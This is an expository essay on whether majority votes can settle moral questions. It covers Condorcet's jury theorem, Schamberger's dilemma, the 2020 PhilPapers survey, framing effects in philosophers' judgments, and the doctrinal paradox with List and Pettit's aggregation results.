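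*Expressivists* think that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, instead of describing a fact. On the simplest version of this view, a poll counts attitudes, which are neither true nor false. More sophisticated expressivists still call moral claims true, but for them "it is true that eating meat is wrong" means roughly the same as "eating meat is wrong". They can call a majority mistaken, or say that most people are usually right about morality, but these are moral judgments too. So they have no morally neutral way to show that voters are competent before using the vote to settle a moral question.

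Philosophers are divided on whether moral questions have objective answers. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 philosophers completed, 62% of those who answered the question on moral realism favored realism and 26% favored anti-realism. On a more detailed question, 58% chose one of two kinds of realism, 21% constructivism, 11% expressivism, and 5% error theory, which holds that moral claims are meant to describe facts but that no such facts exist.

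### Better than a coin

Goodin and Spiekermann think that, if a question has a correct answer, voters can easily be competent enough for the theorem to apply. People with no information and no inclinations would vote at random and be right half the time. Anyone who takes an interest or picks up some relevant information should do a little better, and Goodin and Spiekermann find it hard to see how people in general could do worse than chance. The philosopher James Hawthorne's *Voting in Search of the Public Good* similarly requires voters' average chance of choosing the better policy to be only a little above one half, provided that there are many voters and they follow their own judgment instead of a faction's.

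Estlund argued in 2008 that voters can do worse than a coin flip. If they share a prejudice, such as racism or sexism, they may get many related questions wrong in the same direction. For example, voters who think women are unfit for public life may be wrong about women's schooling, employment and property as well as about whether women should hold office.

Comparing voters with coins is also misleading, because people who lack information about a question can still lean towards one answer. Someone who enjoys meat but has never thought about farms may be almost certain to say that eating it is permissible, and so almost certain to be right if it is and wrong if it isn't. A thousand such people would nearly all give the same answer, whereas a thousand coin flips would split about evenly.

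Goodin and Spiekermann accept that prejudice lowers voters' competence. They hope that democracies reduce its influence, because giving every adult a vote makes the electorate more diverse. Diversity helps if people's biases cancel out, and whether they do depends on the question. Extending the vote to women added voters with strong reason to notice prejudice against women. Animals on factory farms can't vote, so widening the electorate can't offset prejudice against them in the same way.

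How a poll divides up the options can also push competence below one half. In the earlier three-way vote, the correct answer won even though each voter chose it with a probability of only 0.40, because the two wrong answers had probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25. Suppose the correct answer is that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong for everyone, and voters can only answer yes or no to that claim. Voters with the same opinions as before now say yes with probability 0.40 and no with probability 0.60, because supporters of both wrong answers vote no. The majority of a large group is then almost certain to be wrong.

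Goodin and Spiekermann avoid this problem by calling a decision correct if it picks the better of the options on the agenda. That works for a choice between two definite proposals, such as a new bill and the current law, but it doesn't help when one option is the denial of the other, as in many moral questions.

### Schamberger's dilemma

The philosopher Christoph Schamberger argues that jury theorems can't support the general claim that democracies tend to decide correctly, whether one accepts realism, conventionalism or majoritarianism. The argument is mainly about legislatures, whose members have more time and expert advice than ordinary voters.

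Under realism, moral facts don't change constantly or differ from country to country. So if legislators satisfied the theorem's conditions, legislatures should nearly always agree. A majority of 600 independent legislators, each with a 55% chance of being right, would be right more than 99% of the time. If twenty countries' legislatures were each right 99% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, all twenty would agree on about 82% of yes-or-no questions. But actual legislatures disagree about same-sex marriage, euthanasia, drugs and much else, and majorities within a country change their minds. Schamberger concludes that if realism is true, either legislators are no better than random on average or they fail some other condition of the theorem.

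Conventionalism and majoritarianism make it easier for legislators to be competent, since they can use advisers and opinion polls to find out what their community values or what most people want. But the theorem also requires *sincerity*, meaning that voters vote for the answer they believe to be correct. Under conventionalism, the correct answer is the one that fits the community's norms. Some legislators do try to follow those norms or the polls, but others answer a different question because they follow their conscience, pursue what they take to be the national interest, or vote with their party. If we count a vote of conscience as an answer about the community's norms, we have no reason to expect it to be right. So we can't assume that legislators are both competent and sincere by these standards.

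Schamberger adds that both views leave too little room for criticism. If a community's norms condemn same-sex marriage, a conventionalist has to say that the community is correct to prohibit it. A critic could still say that legislators misread the norms, but not that the norms are unjust.

Ordinary people answering a survey may not be sincere either. Hill and Garner, in *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, describe American studies that compared direct questions on sensitive subjects with unobtrusive ones, which let people reveal a view without openly admitting it. About 30% of Americans hid their opposition to affirmative action when asked directly. In another study, 26% of liberals said they wanted to restrict immigration when asked directly, but the unobtrusive questions put the figure at 71%, so the direct questions produced a majority for the opposite view. These questions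 were about policy, but people could also hide their opinions about animals if they feel that one answer is the respectable one.

### Other explanations for disagreement between countries

A realist could reply that democracies are young and will converge as they mature. More and more countries allow same-sex marriage, for example. Schamberger doubts that this is typical, since economic and social policies swing back and forth as governments change. Countries can also converge on a mistake. Many Western states have restricted immigration and asylum, and Schamberger presumes that most political philosophers would see this as a sign of moral decline. Schamberger may be right about what they think, but the argument then relies on the majority view of another group whose competence is in question.

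Another reply is that the correct policy depends on local circumstances. More public spending might be right for a wealthy country with a stagnant economy and wrong for a heavily indebted one. Schamberger accepts this but thinks it explains little of the disagreement on matters such as abortion and euthanasia. Utilitarians, who judge policies by how well they satisfy everyone's interests, could in principle recommend different laws for countries with different preferences, but they rarely do so on these subjects because so much is at stake for the people directly affected. Schamberger also imagines British and American legislators settling in each other's countries, getting to know them well, and swapping seats. The British would probably spend more on health care and shorten most prison sentences. If so, their disagreement comes from their values as well as their countries' circumstances.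 This is conjecture, but it is hard to believe that the two groups would simply keep each other's policies.

Public acceptance of a law may also be a reason to adopt it, because laws that people resent tend to work badly. Schamberger grants that this could justify minor differences between countries' laws. But a seriously unjust law is still unjust even if it is popular, so public acceptance can't make opposite laws on euthanasia both correct.

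Some defenders of democracy make only the weaker claim that democracies are right more often than other governments. Schamberger thinks that disagreement between democracies undermines this claim too, but that seems too strong. Two democracies that were each right 60% of the time, with unrelated errors, would disagree on 48% of yes-or-no questions, but both would still do better than a dictator who was right half the time.

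Frequent disagreement could instead come from shared error. Legislators in one country share a history, a religious background and the same news, and these can mislead most of them at once. Suppose that in each country these influences lead most legislators to the right answer on 80% of questions and to the wrong answer on the other 20%. A very large legislature is then right about 80% of the time. If the influences in two countries are unrelated, their legislatures disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of questions. So frequent disagreement is compatible with average competence well above one half, but not with the near-certainty of being right that Condorcet's theorem gives for large groups.

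Countries' errors are related, because religions, trade and media cross borders and nearly every country has a long tradition of eating meat. If the errors were unrelated, each country could count as a voter, and a majority of eleven countries, each right 80% of the time, would be right about 99% of the time. The rate of disagreement doesn't show that countries are usually right, because legislatures that were right only 20% of the time would also disagree on 32% of questions.

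### Why a vote cannot certify itself

The same ambiguity affects a single poll. A 60 to 40 split in a large group fits an average competence of 0.6 exactly as well as 0.4, so Goodin and Estlund look for other grounds to choose between the two.

Asking the same people about more questions can show who tends to agree with whom, but not which side is right. If the correct answer to every question were reversed and each voter's probability of being right changed from *p* to 1 − *p*, every possible pattern of votes would be exactly as probable as before.

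Breaking the tie requires information from outside the votes. Testing people on a few questions with known answers would show whether they are competent on those questions. This would help with a contested question only if people who are right about the known ones also tend to be right about the contested one.

### Settled questions and convergence

Some moral questions seem to have known answers. Western democracies have abolished slavery, protected freedom of religion and banned discrimination against minorities, and Schamberger thinks we have good reason to believe these decisions were correct. One could therefore check how often past majorities gave the answers that now seem obvious.

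Such a check relies on the judgment of people who now find the answers obvious. It also provides little evidence about questions that are still contested, which may be harder. And majorities have sometimes been wrong. If a society accepted a practice for generations and then condemned it, with no relevant change in circumstances, most of its members were wrong at one time or the other.

Growing agreement over time could also be evidence that people are competent, but Condorcet's theorem doesn't predict it. If each voter independently has a 0.6 chance of being right, about 40% of them will be wrong however large the group is. Lasting disagreement between individuals is therefore compatible with a reliable majority. Schamberger's argument instead compares the majorities of large groups, which should nearly always agree if each is almost certainly right.

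Still, if people keep finding new evidence and better arguments, one might expect more of them to reach the correct answer. Whether a growing consensus is good evidence depends on how it formed. Hill and Garner describe Solomon Asch's psychology experiments, in which people judging the lengths of lines made mistakes 1% of the time when alone and 37% of the time when several of Asch's confederates agreed on a wrong answer. A later review of such experiments found that people conformed about as much when the group wouldn't learn their answers, so at least some of them probably came to believe what the others said. A moral consensus could grow in the same way, with each convert making the next one more likely.

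### What philosophers believe

Professional philosophers might seem the best people to poll. They know the arguments and have practice in assessing them. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the 2020 survey, mostly from English-speaking countries, and 23% completed it. These are their answers to some of the moral questions:

| Question | Most popular answer | Main alternative |
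|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first trimester | Permissible, 82% | Impermissible, 13% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | Permissible, 18% |
| Genetic engineering of humans | Permissible, 64% | Impermissible, 19% |
| Diverting a trolley from five people towards one | Divert it, 63% | Don't, 13% |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will kill five | Don't push, 56% | Push, 22% |
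| Eating animals in ordinary circumstances | Permissible, 48% | Impermissible, about 45% |

Philosophers largely agree about abortion and capital punishment, which divide the public in many countries. They may have been persuaded by good arguments, or they may share a political outlook. They also preferred socialism to capitalism by 53% to 30%. They are almost evenly split on eating animals, the question closest to the example of factory farming. Setting aside other answers, 52% called it permissible. By Goodin and Estlund's reasoning, the philosophers' average competence on this question is about 0.52 if eating animals is permissible and 0.48 if it isn't, and it is hard to be confident in either figure.

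Philosophers' views also seem to change slowly. Among people who answered both this survey and the 2009 survey, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points. Bourget and Chalmers say this fits the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds, although changes in opposite directions would cancel out in these figures. They don't claim the survey is a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

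Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophy has not converged on answers to its big questions nearly as much as the hard sciences have on theirs. In the 2009 survey, the view that there is an external world we can know about was the only answer to any of the thirty questions with more than 80% support. For 23 questions, the leading answer had less than 60%. Chalmers also compares the 23 problems that David Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900 with the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). By 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven more, while philosophers had reached general agreement on none of Russell's.

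Chalmers's main explanation is that philosophers can nearly always reject an argument by denying one of its premises. Mathematicians start from axioms that everyone accepts, and scientists from observations that others can repeat. A philosophical argument for a strong conclusion usually needs a further premise that opponents can deny without giving up much. For example, if someone argues that eating meat is wrong because causing avoidable suffering is wrong, opponents will deny that this principle applies to animals. Both sides may then refine their views without coming any closer to agreement.

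*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (January 2026) again described a lack of convergence on the big questions, despite long-term growth in the output of professional philosophy. But Maslen (2024) argues in *Does Philosophy Make Less Progress than Other Academic Fields?* that we can't currently tell whether it does. Chalmers also allows that philosophers have made other kinds of progress, such as refuting particular theories and better understanding the arguments for a view.

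Even if philosophers did converge, they might converge on a mistake. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, argues that on many questions we have no good reason to think philosophers' average competence, meaning their probability of being right, is above one half. The argument rests on *myside bias*, the tendency to look for, produce and assess evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Smith reports that intelligent people show this bias as much as anyone else.

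If philosophers tend to keep their strong convictions, their competence on a question depends on how many started out with the correct view, which no one can determine without already knowing the answer. Smith thinks the bias is more likely to affect concrete questions, such as how to live or what governments should do, than abstract ones, such as the rules of modal logic, because people have strong opinions about the concrete ones before they study philosophy. That would make polls on contested moral questions less reliable. But abstract questions can be affected too. The philosopher G. A. Cohen observed that most of his peers at Oxford accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most of those who had studied at Harvard did not. Where they studied seems to have influenced their views, and it is hard to see why that should be a guide to the truth.

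Smith concludes that philosophers' agreement on many questions gives us not even a weak reason to accept what they agree on. The argument doesn't support a conclusion this strong. For someone with no leaning on the question, philosophers' agreement is worthless only if they seem just as likely to lean towards error as towards the truth. Smith gives good reasons to be unsure which way they lean, but someone can be unsure without thinking the chances are exactly even.

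### Changing the order and the wording

If people's answers to the same question change with how it is presented, at least one of the answers is wrong, so we can detect some errors without knowing the correct answer. In early experiments that tested for such errors, ordinary people's judgments about moral cases shifted with irrelevant details, such as the order of the cases. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann 2021) describes the most popular response, the *expertise defence*, which holds that these results might not apply to philosophers because most participants had no philosophical training. Tobia and colleagues explain that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less subject to irrelevant influences.

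Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. In their 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they looked for conditions under which expertise would help, testing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

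Each participant judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar at the cost of one life. In "Switch", someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The second way was either "Push", in which someone pushes a person into the boxcar's path, or "Drop", in which someone uses a lever to drop a person there. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, because people who had just condemned Push or Drop tended to judge Switch more harshly.

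The order of the cases could change the majority view. Drop and Switch got the same rating from 46% of participants when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first. Philosophy professors who specialised in ethics were no less affected, with 26% rating their two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. There were only 99 of these professors, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that specialists were less affected than other philosophers. Philosophers who reported expertise on these very cases, or stable prior opinions about them, weren't less affected either.

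Changing the wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. Another scenario involved a nuclear accident. In the first scenario they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the description mentioned deaths, but only 32% did when it mentioned lives saved. For the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%.

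The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions aren't equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. If it did, the wording should have mattered as much in the second case people saw, but their answers to that case were closer to an even split. In half of the trials, the researchers also made participants wait 15 seconds and asked them to consider other ways of describing the case. These participants took roughly twice as long to answer, but the effects were no smaller.

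Philosophers' average competence across the two descriptions was about 0.56 if the gamble is correct under both, and 0.44 if the safe programme is. Their inconsistency therefore shows that their competence on such cases is well below 1, but not whether it is above one half. Consistency wouldn't show that either, since a firmly prejudiced person may give the same wrong answer under either wording.

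Philosophers may still be better than other people at parts of moral reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention earlier studies in which philosophers did unusually well on problems with tempting wrong answers and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence better than comparison groups. Such skills could matter more when people have time to work through an argument than when they react to an unusual case.

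Participants in the 2015 study also judged the Doctrine of the Double Effect, the principle that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one person as a side effect of saving them. The order of the earlier cases barely affected philosophers' answers, with 59% endorsing the principle if they had seen Switch first and 62% if they had seen it second. The difference was larger in the 2012 study, where 62% endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 46% after seeing it second. Philosophers may sometimes keep a principle while their judgments of the cases shift, and at other times adjust the principle to fit those judgments.

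## Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

Moral judgments usually depend on other judgments, such as whether a principle is right and what the facts of the case are. A group can vote on those and work out what follows, or vote directly on the final question. The two methods can give opposite answers even if every voter is consistent.

### The doctrinal paradox

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo agree that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong if two premises are both true, and permissible otherwise. One premise is that it is wrong to make animals suffer for a tastier meal. The other is that buying this meat adds to the suffering, which some people doubt because one shopper's choices may not change how many animals farmers raise. Their opinions are:

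| | Causing this suffering for a meal is wrong | Buying the meat adds to the suffering | Eating the meat is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Under a *premise-based procedure*, the group votes on each premise and infers the conclusion from the results, so it decides that eating the meat is wrong. Under a *conclusion-based procedure*, it votes only on the conclusion and decides that eating the meat is permissible. The results differ even though nobody has reasoned badly, because each premise has a majority but only Ana belongs to both majorities. A panel of nine models would split in the same way if three shared Ana's opinions, three Ben's and three Cleo's. It would accept each premise and reject the conclusion, each time by six votes to three.

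Legal scholars named this conflict the *doctrinal paradox* because it arises when several judges apply a legal doctrine. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, traces it to Lewis Kornhauser's 1992 definition and a 1993 paper by Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. In their example, a defendant owes damages if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges hold the same pattern of opinions as Ana, Ben and Cleo. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) gives a real case from the US Supreme Court, *Arizona v. Fulminante*, in which the justices had to decide whether a confession was coerced and whether it had affected the trial's outcome.

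*A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) quotes Kornhauser and Sager as admitting that they had "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed" in such cases. They suggested that the judges first vote on which procedure to use. But judges who can foresee the results may choose the procedure that gives the verdict they want. Ben and Cleo would then outvote Ana on the procedure, just as they do on the conclusion.

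The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2001 that the problem affects any group that has to give reasons for its decisions, and called it the *discursive dilemma*. Mongin insists that this differs from the doctrinal paradox. Kornhauser and Sager were concerned with two procedures that give conflicting verdicts, and Pettit with a group whose majority opinions contradict one another, whether or not anyone regards some of them as premises. For example, a political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September against cutting anything else.

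*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that numerical estimates can conflict in the same way. Suppose three experts each estimate the number of animals a practice harms, the harm to each animal, and the total harm, which is the product of the other two. In suitable units, their estimates are 1, 3 and 3; 2, 2 and 4; and 3, 1 and 3. Each expert's estimates are consistent, but the medians are 2, 2 and 3, and the averages are 2, 2 and 3.3. In both cases, the total should be 4 to match the other two figures.

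### List and Pettit's theorem

One might hope to avoid the problem with a better rule than majority voting. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule of a very broad kind can avoid it. They consider a group that judges at least two premises, *P* and *Q*, along with "both are true" and "they are not both true". Each member's judgments are *complete* (for each proposition, the member accepts either it or its negation), *consistent* (never both), and *deductively closed* (the member accepts whatever follows from the propositions they accept). List and Pettit require the group's judgments to have the same three properties. They also set three conditions on the rule that combines the members' judgments:

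- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of opinions that such members could have.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which opinions.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule meets all these requirements. Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat two propositions the same way if equally many voters accept them. Two of our three voters accept *P*, two accept *Q*, and two accept "not both", so the group must accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting all three would be inconsistent. If the group rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "both are true", and it then has to accept *P*, which it rejected.

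The same argument covers larger groups. Adding one person who accepts both premises and one who rejects both gives each of the three propositions one more supporter, so they still have equal support. Repeating this covers every odd number of voters from three upwards. In an even group, half the members could accept "both are true" and half could accept "not both", so the group must accept both of these propositions or neither.

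Systematicity is the most questionable condition, since a group might sensibly treat principles and conclusions differently. Mongin reviews later theorems that need only *independence*, which lets the rule vary from one proposition to another but still requires the group's judgment on each proposition to depend only on members' opinions about that proposition. When the propositions have enough logical connections, the only rules that satisfy independence and a few other conditions are degenerate ones, such as letting one person decide everything.

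Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation*, obtained a similar result while requiring independence only for the premises. They added the modest condition that the group must accept anything that all its members accept. A premise vote can violate even this condition. In List and Pettit's example, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each worker rejects a different premise, so every premise passes by two to one, and the group buys a device that every member opposes buying. This couldn't happen with only two premises, because two majorities of the same group always overlap, so at least one member would accept both premises.

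### Ways out

A group can escape the theorem by giving up one of its requirements. List and Pettit think a group could reasonably give up systematicity, universal domain, completeness or anonymity. Giving up consistency or deductive closure seems much worse, because the group would contradict itself or refuse to accept what follows from its own views.

The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because the group votes by majority only on the premises and derives its other judgments from the results. Its judgments are consistent as long as the premises are logically independent, meaning that any combination of them could be true.

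Another option is to give up universal domain and hope that the troublesome patterns of opinion don't occur. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) proved that majority voting works if opinions have *unidimensional alignment*, which means we can line people up so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it stands on one side of everyone who rejects it. In an odd group, the person in the middle then belongs to every majority, so the group's judgments are that person's. We can't line up our three voters this way, because Ana would have to stand between Ben and Cleo for the premises but at one end for the conclusion. If Cleo rejected both premises, the order Ana, Ben, Cleo would work and the group would share Ben's opinions.

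Opinions about meat may well fall along one dimension, from most to least sympathetic to vegetarianism. But this might be because people first pick a conclusion and then accept whatever premises support it. The group's judgments would then be consistent, but their consistency would be no evidence that they are true.

If the group gives up completeness, it can leave some questions undecided. With three propositions, it could accept only judgments that more than two thirds of its members share. Fewer than a third of the members reject each accepted judgment, so at least one member accepts them all, and the judgments must be consistent. Ana, Ben and Cleo would decide nothing, because no judgment has more than two thirds support. Giving up anonymity is simpler, since a chair could decide whenever the majorities conflict, but people who disagree about ethics are unlikely to agree on a chair.

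*Distance-based* rules instead select the consistent set of judgments closest to the voters' opinions. Klaus Nehring and Marcus Pivato have studied one of these, the median rule, which minimises the total number of disagreements between the group's judgments and its members'. For our three voters, adopting Ana's opinions gives four disagreements, since Ben and Cleo each differ from her on one premise and on the conclusion. Adopting Ben's or Cleo's opinions also gives four, so the result is a three-way tie. If a disagreement about the conclusion counts even slightly less than one about a premise, Ana's opinions win. If it counts slightly more, the group rejects the conclusion. The group therefore still has to decide how much the conclusion matters compared with the premises.

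### Which vote finds the truth

A consistent answer can still be false. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, used Condorcet's model to work out whether voting on the premises or on the conclusion is more often right. In their example, a university department votes on whether to give a candidate tenure, which requires good teaching and good research. Each voter judges each premise correctly with the same probability *p*, above one half. Being right about one premise makes a voter no more likely to be right about the other, and one voter's errors are unrelated to another's. Voters accept the conclusion if they accept both premises.

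Suppose that *p* is 0.6 and both premises are true. Each voter accepts both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In a large group, about 36% of voters therefore accept the conclusion, so a conclusion vote almost certainly gives the wrong answer. About 60% accept each premise, so a premise vote almost certainly gives the right answer. For a large conclusion vote to succeed, *p*² must exceed one half, so *p* must be above √0.5, or about 0.707. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) shows that for *k* premises the threshold is the *k*th root of one half, which is 0.79 for three premises and 0.93 for ten.

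When at least one premise is false, the conclusion vote does better. A voter then wrongly accepts the conclusion only by accepting every false premise along with any true one, which happens with probability 0.24 if one premise is true and 0.16 if neither is. These are the probabilities that each procedure gives the right conclusion:

| | Premise vote, 3 voters | Conclusion vote, 3 voters | Premise vote, 101 voters | Conclusion vote, 101 voters |
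|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.96 | below 0.01 |
| One true | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| Neither true | 0.88 | 0.93 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Average, if each premise is true half the time | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

The conclusion vote is slightly more accurate on average than the premise vote with three voters and much less accurate with 101. Its average of 0.75 in the large group is no better than rejecting every conclusion, because both premises are true in only a quarter of cases. Bovens and Rabinowicz found that the conclusion vote tends to do better when there are few voters, their competence is low, and the premises are unlikely to be true.

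Small groups do badly with premise votes because narrow majorities for two premises don't make it likely that both are true. Suppose our three voters each have a competence of 0.6 and each premise was as likely to be true as false before the vote. A vote of two to one makes each premise 60% probable, so the probability that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The group should therefore reject the conclusion, even though a majority accepted each premise. For the nine models that accepted each premise by six to three, the probability is 77% that each premise is true and about 60% that both are. That group should accept the conclusion, although six of its nine members reject it.

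Someone who saw only the nine models' votes on the conclusion would reach a different result. Before the vote, the probability that both premises were true was 25%. Learning that three models accept the conclusion and six reject it raises that probability to about 32%. The vote is slight evidence for the conclusion, even though most of the models reject it, because only 36% of such voters would be expected to accept the conclusion if it were true. So a majority against a conclusion that depends on several premises can be very weak evidence that the conclusion is false.

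The result reverses when either premise alone is enough for the conclusion. Suppose an act is wrong if it breaks a promise or harms someone, and it does neither. A voter with a competence of 0.6 has only a 0.36 probability of seeing that both premises are false, so a large group voting on the conclusion wrongly condemns the act. Majority voting on the conclusion can therefore be too harsh when any one of several conditions makes an act wrong, and too lenient when wrongness requires all of them.

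List notes that these results depend heavily on the assumption that a voter's judgments of the two premises are unrelated. Suppose each voter is right about each premise 60% of the time. If those who are right about one premise are always right about the other, they are right about both 60% of the time, and the two procedures always agree. If the correlation is weaker, it must still exceed about 0.58 for a large group voting on the conclusion to recognise that both premises are true. Voting on the premises also depends on different voters' errors on each premise being mostly unrelated. If shared errors limit the majority verdict of a huge group to 80% accuracy on each premise, the group will be right about two unrelated premises only 64% of the time.

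### Being right for the right reasons

A group can reach a true conclusion from false premises. Suppose that buying the meat adds to the suffering but that causing this suffering for a meal is permissible. A group that gets both premises wrong will still conclude, correctly, that eating the meat is permissible. But it will get related questions wrong, such as whether to ban the farms.

Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also calculated how often each procedure gives the right conclusion for the right reasons. A premise vote does this when the majority is right about each premise, and a conclusion vote does it when a majority of voters are each right about both premises. With three voters and a competence of 0.6, the probability is 0.42 for a premise vote and 0.30 for a conclusion vote, whichever premises are true. If neither premise is true, a conclusion vote gives the right answer 93% of the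 time, but most voters are right about both premises only 30% of the time.

By this measure, the premise vote always does better in their model, a result they also report in the longer *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006). If most voters are right about both premises, the majority is right on each premise. But the majority can be right on each premise without most voters being right about both, as in the table with Ana, Ben and Cleo if both premises are true.

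How much this matters depends on what the group wants from the vote. Pettit and other supporters of deliberative democracy want governments to give reasons that citizens can challenge, and a premise vote puts those reasons on record. But some philosophers think a belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable method, and Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that, on this view, a conclusion vote may sometimes be the better source of knowledge. On contested moral questions, a premise vote also gives people reasons they can check. For example, economists can test a group's published majority opinion on whether purchases affect farming, even though nobody can look up whether eating meat is wrong.

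### How often the majorities conflict

List calculated how often the paradox occurs if voters form their opinions independently and all have the same chances of holding each combination of opinions. The result depends on those chances:

| Chance of accepting both premises / only *P* / only *Q* / neither | 3 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
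| 26% / 25% / 25% / 24% | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 24% / 27% / 25% / 24% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 49% / 20% / 20% / 11% | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 51% / 20% / 20% / 9% | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0 |

In a very large group, the paradox is almost certain if more than half the voters accept each premise but fewer than half accept both. A difference of one or two percentage points in support can therefore change the probability of the paradox from near 0 to near 1 as the group grows. Voters with a competence of 0.6 will almost certainly produce the paradox in a large group if both premises are true, and almost certainly won't if either is false. The paradox can't occur if more than three quarters of voters accept each of two premises, because more than half must then accept both.

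List's calculations assume that everyone has the same chances. In *The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes*, Liu and Xia (2022) let those chances differ between voters. In their model, an imaginary adversary chooses each voter's leanings from a fixed set of possibilities, and chance then determines each voter's actual opinions independently. They calculated the probability of the paradox when the adversary tries to cause it and when the adversary tries to prevent it. Under mild assumptions, as the number of voters, *n*, grows, this probability either is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, or stays above some fixed level.

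The 1/√*n* case requires a conclusion that depends on a single premise, so it doesn't apply to arguments that need two. For those, the risk of the paradox either vanishes quickly as the group grows or persists however large the group is. It vanishes, for example, if every voter has either a 64% or a 70% chance of accepting both premises. It persists if each voter either is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on *P* and *Q*, or has a 32% chance each of accepting both premises, only *P* and only *Q*. Even assigning these two leanings to voters so as to minimize the risk wouldn't make it vanish.

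These results don't show how often actual groups face the paradox. Liu and Xia explain that researchers have little data, because courts and similar bodies decide relatively few cases and often keep their votes private. List mentions a study of three related environmental proposals on the California ballot in 1990. Two passed and the third was rejected, but fewer than 6% of the sampled voters supported that combination. It would presumably have lost if people had voted on it as a whole, even though each of its parts had a majority. No such vote was held, so this wasn't an instance of the paradox.

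### Which premises to vote on

The case for premise voting is strongest in court, where the law determines which issues matter and how they bear on the verdict. In ethics, people dispute both. List and Pettit point out that nothing about a proposition marks it as a premise. Someone who believes we should always save the greater number may infer that it is right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. Someone else may be certain that pushing him is wrong and infer that the principle is false. A group that votes on the principle first has already sided with the people who trust principles more than cases.

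People can also dispute the connection between the premises and the conclusion. Ana, Ben and Cleo agree that eating the meat is wrong if and only if both premises are true. Other people might think it wrong for religious or environmental reasons even if one premise is false. They might also think it permissible for someone who can't afford other food, even if both premises are true. If the group votes on the connection too, it becomes another premise the majority can get wrong.

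The result of a premise vote can also depend on how far back in the argument the group starts. Suppose 40% of people think it is wrong to make animals suffer for a meal because animals have rights, another 40% think it is wrong because the pain outweighs the pleasure, and 20% don't think it is wrong. In a vote on whether it is wrong, 80% would say yes, but in a vote on the two reasons, 60% would reject each one. A group that accepts a claim only when it accepts a reason for it would then reject a view that 80% of its members hold. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe the same instability with an abstract example, and note that conclusion votes don't have it. This matters in ethics, where people often agree on a verdict for different reasons. Three quarters of the philosophers in the 2020 survey opposed capital punishment, but if they voted on their reasons, there might not be a majority for any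 single reason.

Another objection is that people may judge cases better than principles. In Bovens and Rabinowicz's model, voters derive the conclusion from the premises, so their reliability on the conclusion is limited by their reliability on the premises. But many people judge a case directly and look for principles afterwards. Suppose each voter has a 0.65 chance of being right about the case, but only a 0.45 chance of being right about a true principle that the conclusion depends on. If voters' errors are independent, a large group will almost certainly be right if it votes on the conclusion and wrong if it votes on the premises.

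But the order and wording effects among philosophers show that judgments of cases can be unreliable too. Opinions about principles weren't consistently steadier in those studies, and a steady opinion can be wrong, so neither kind of judgment is clearly more reliable.

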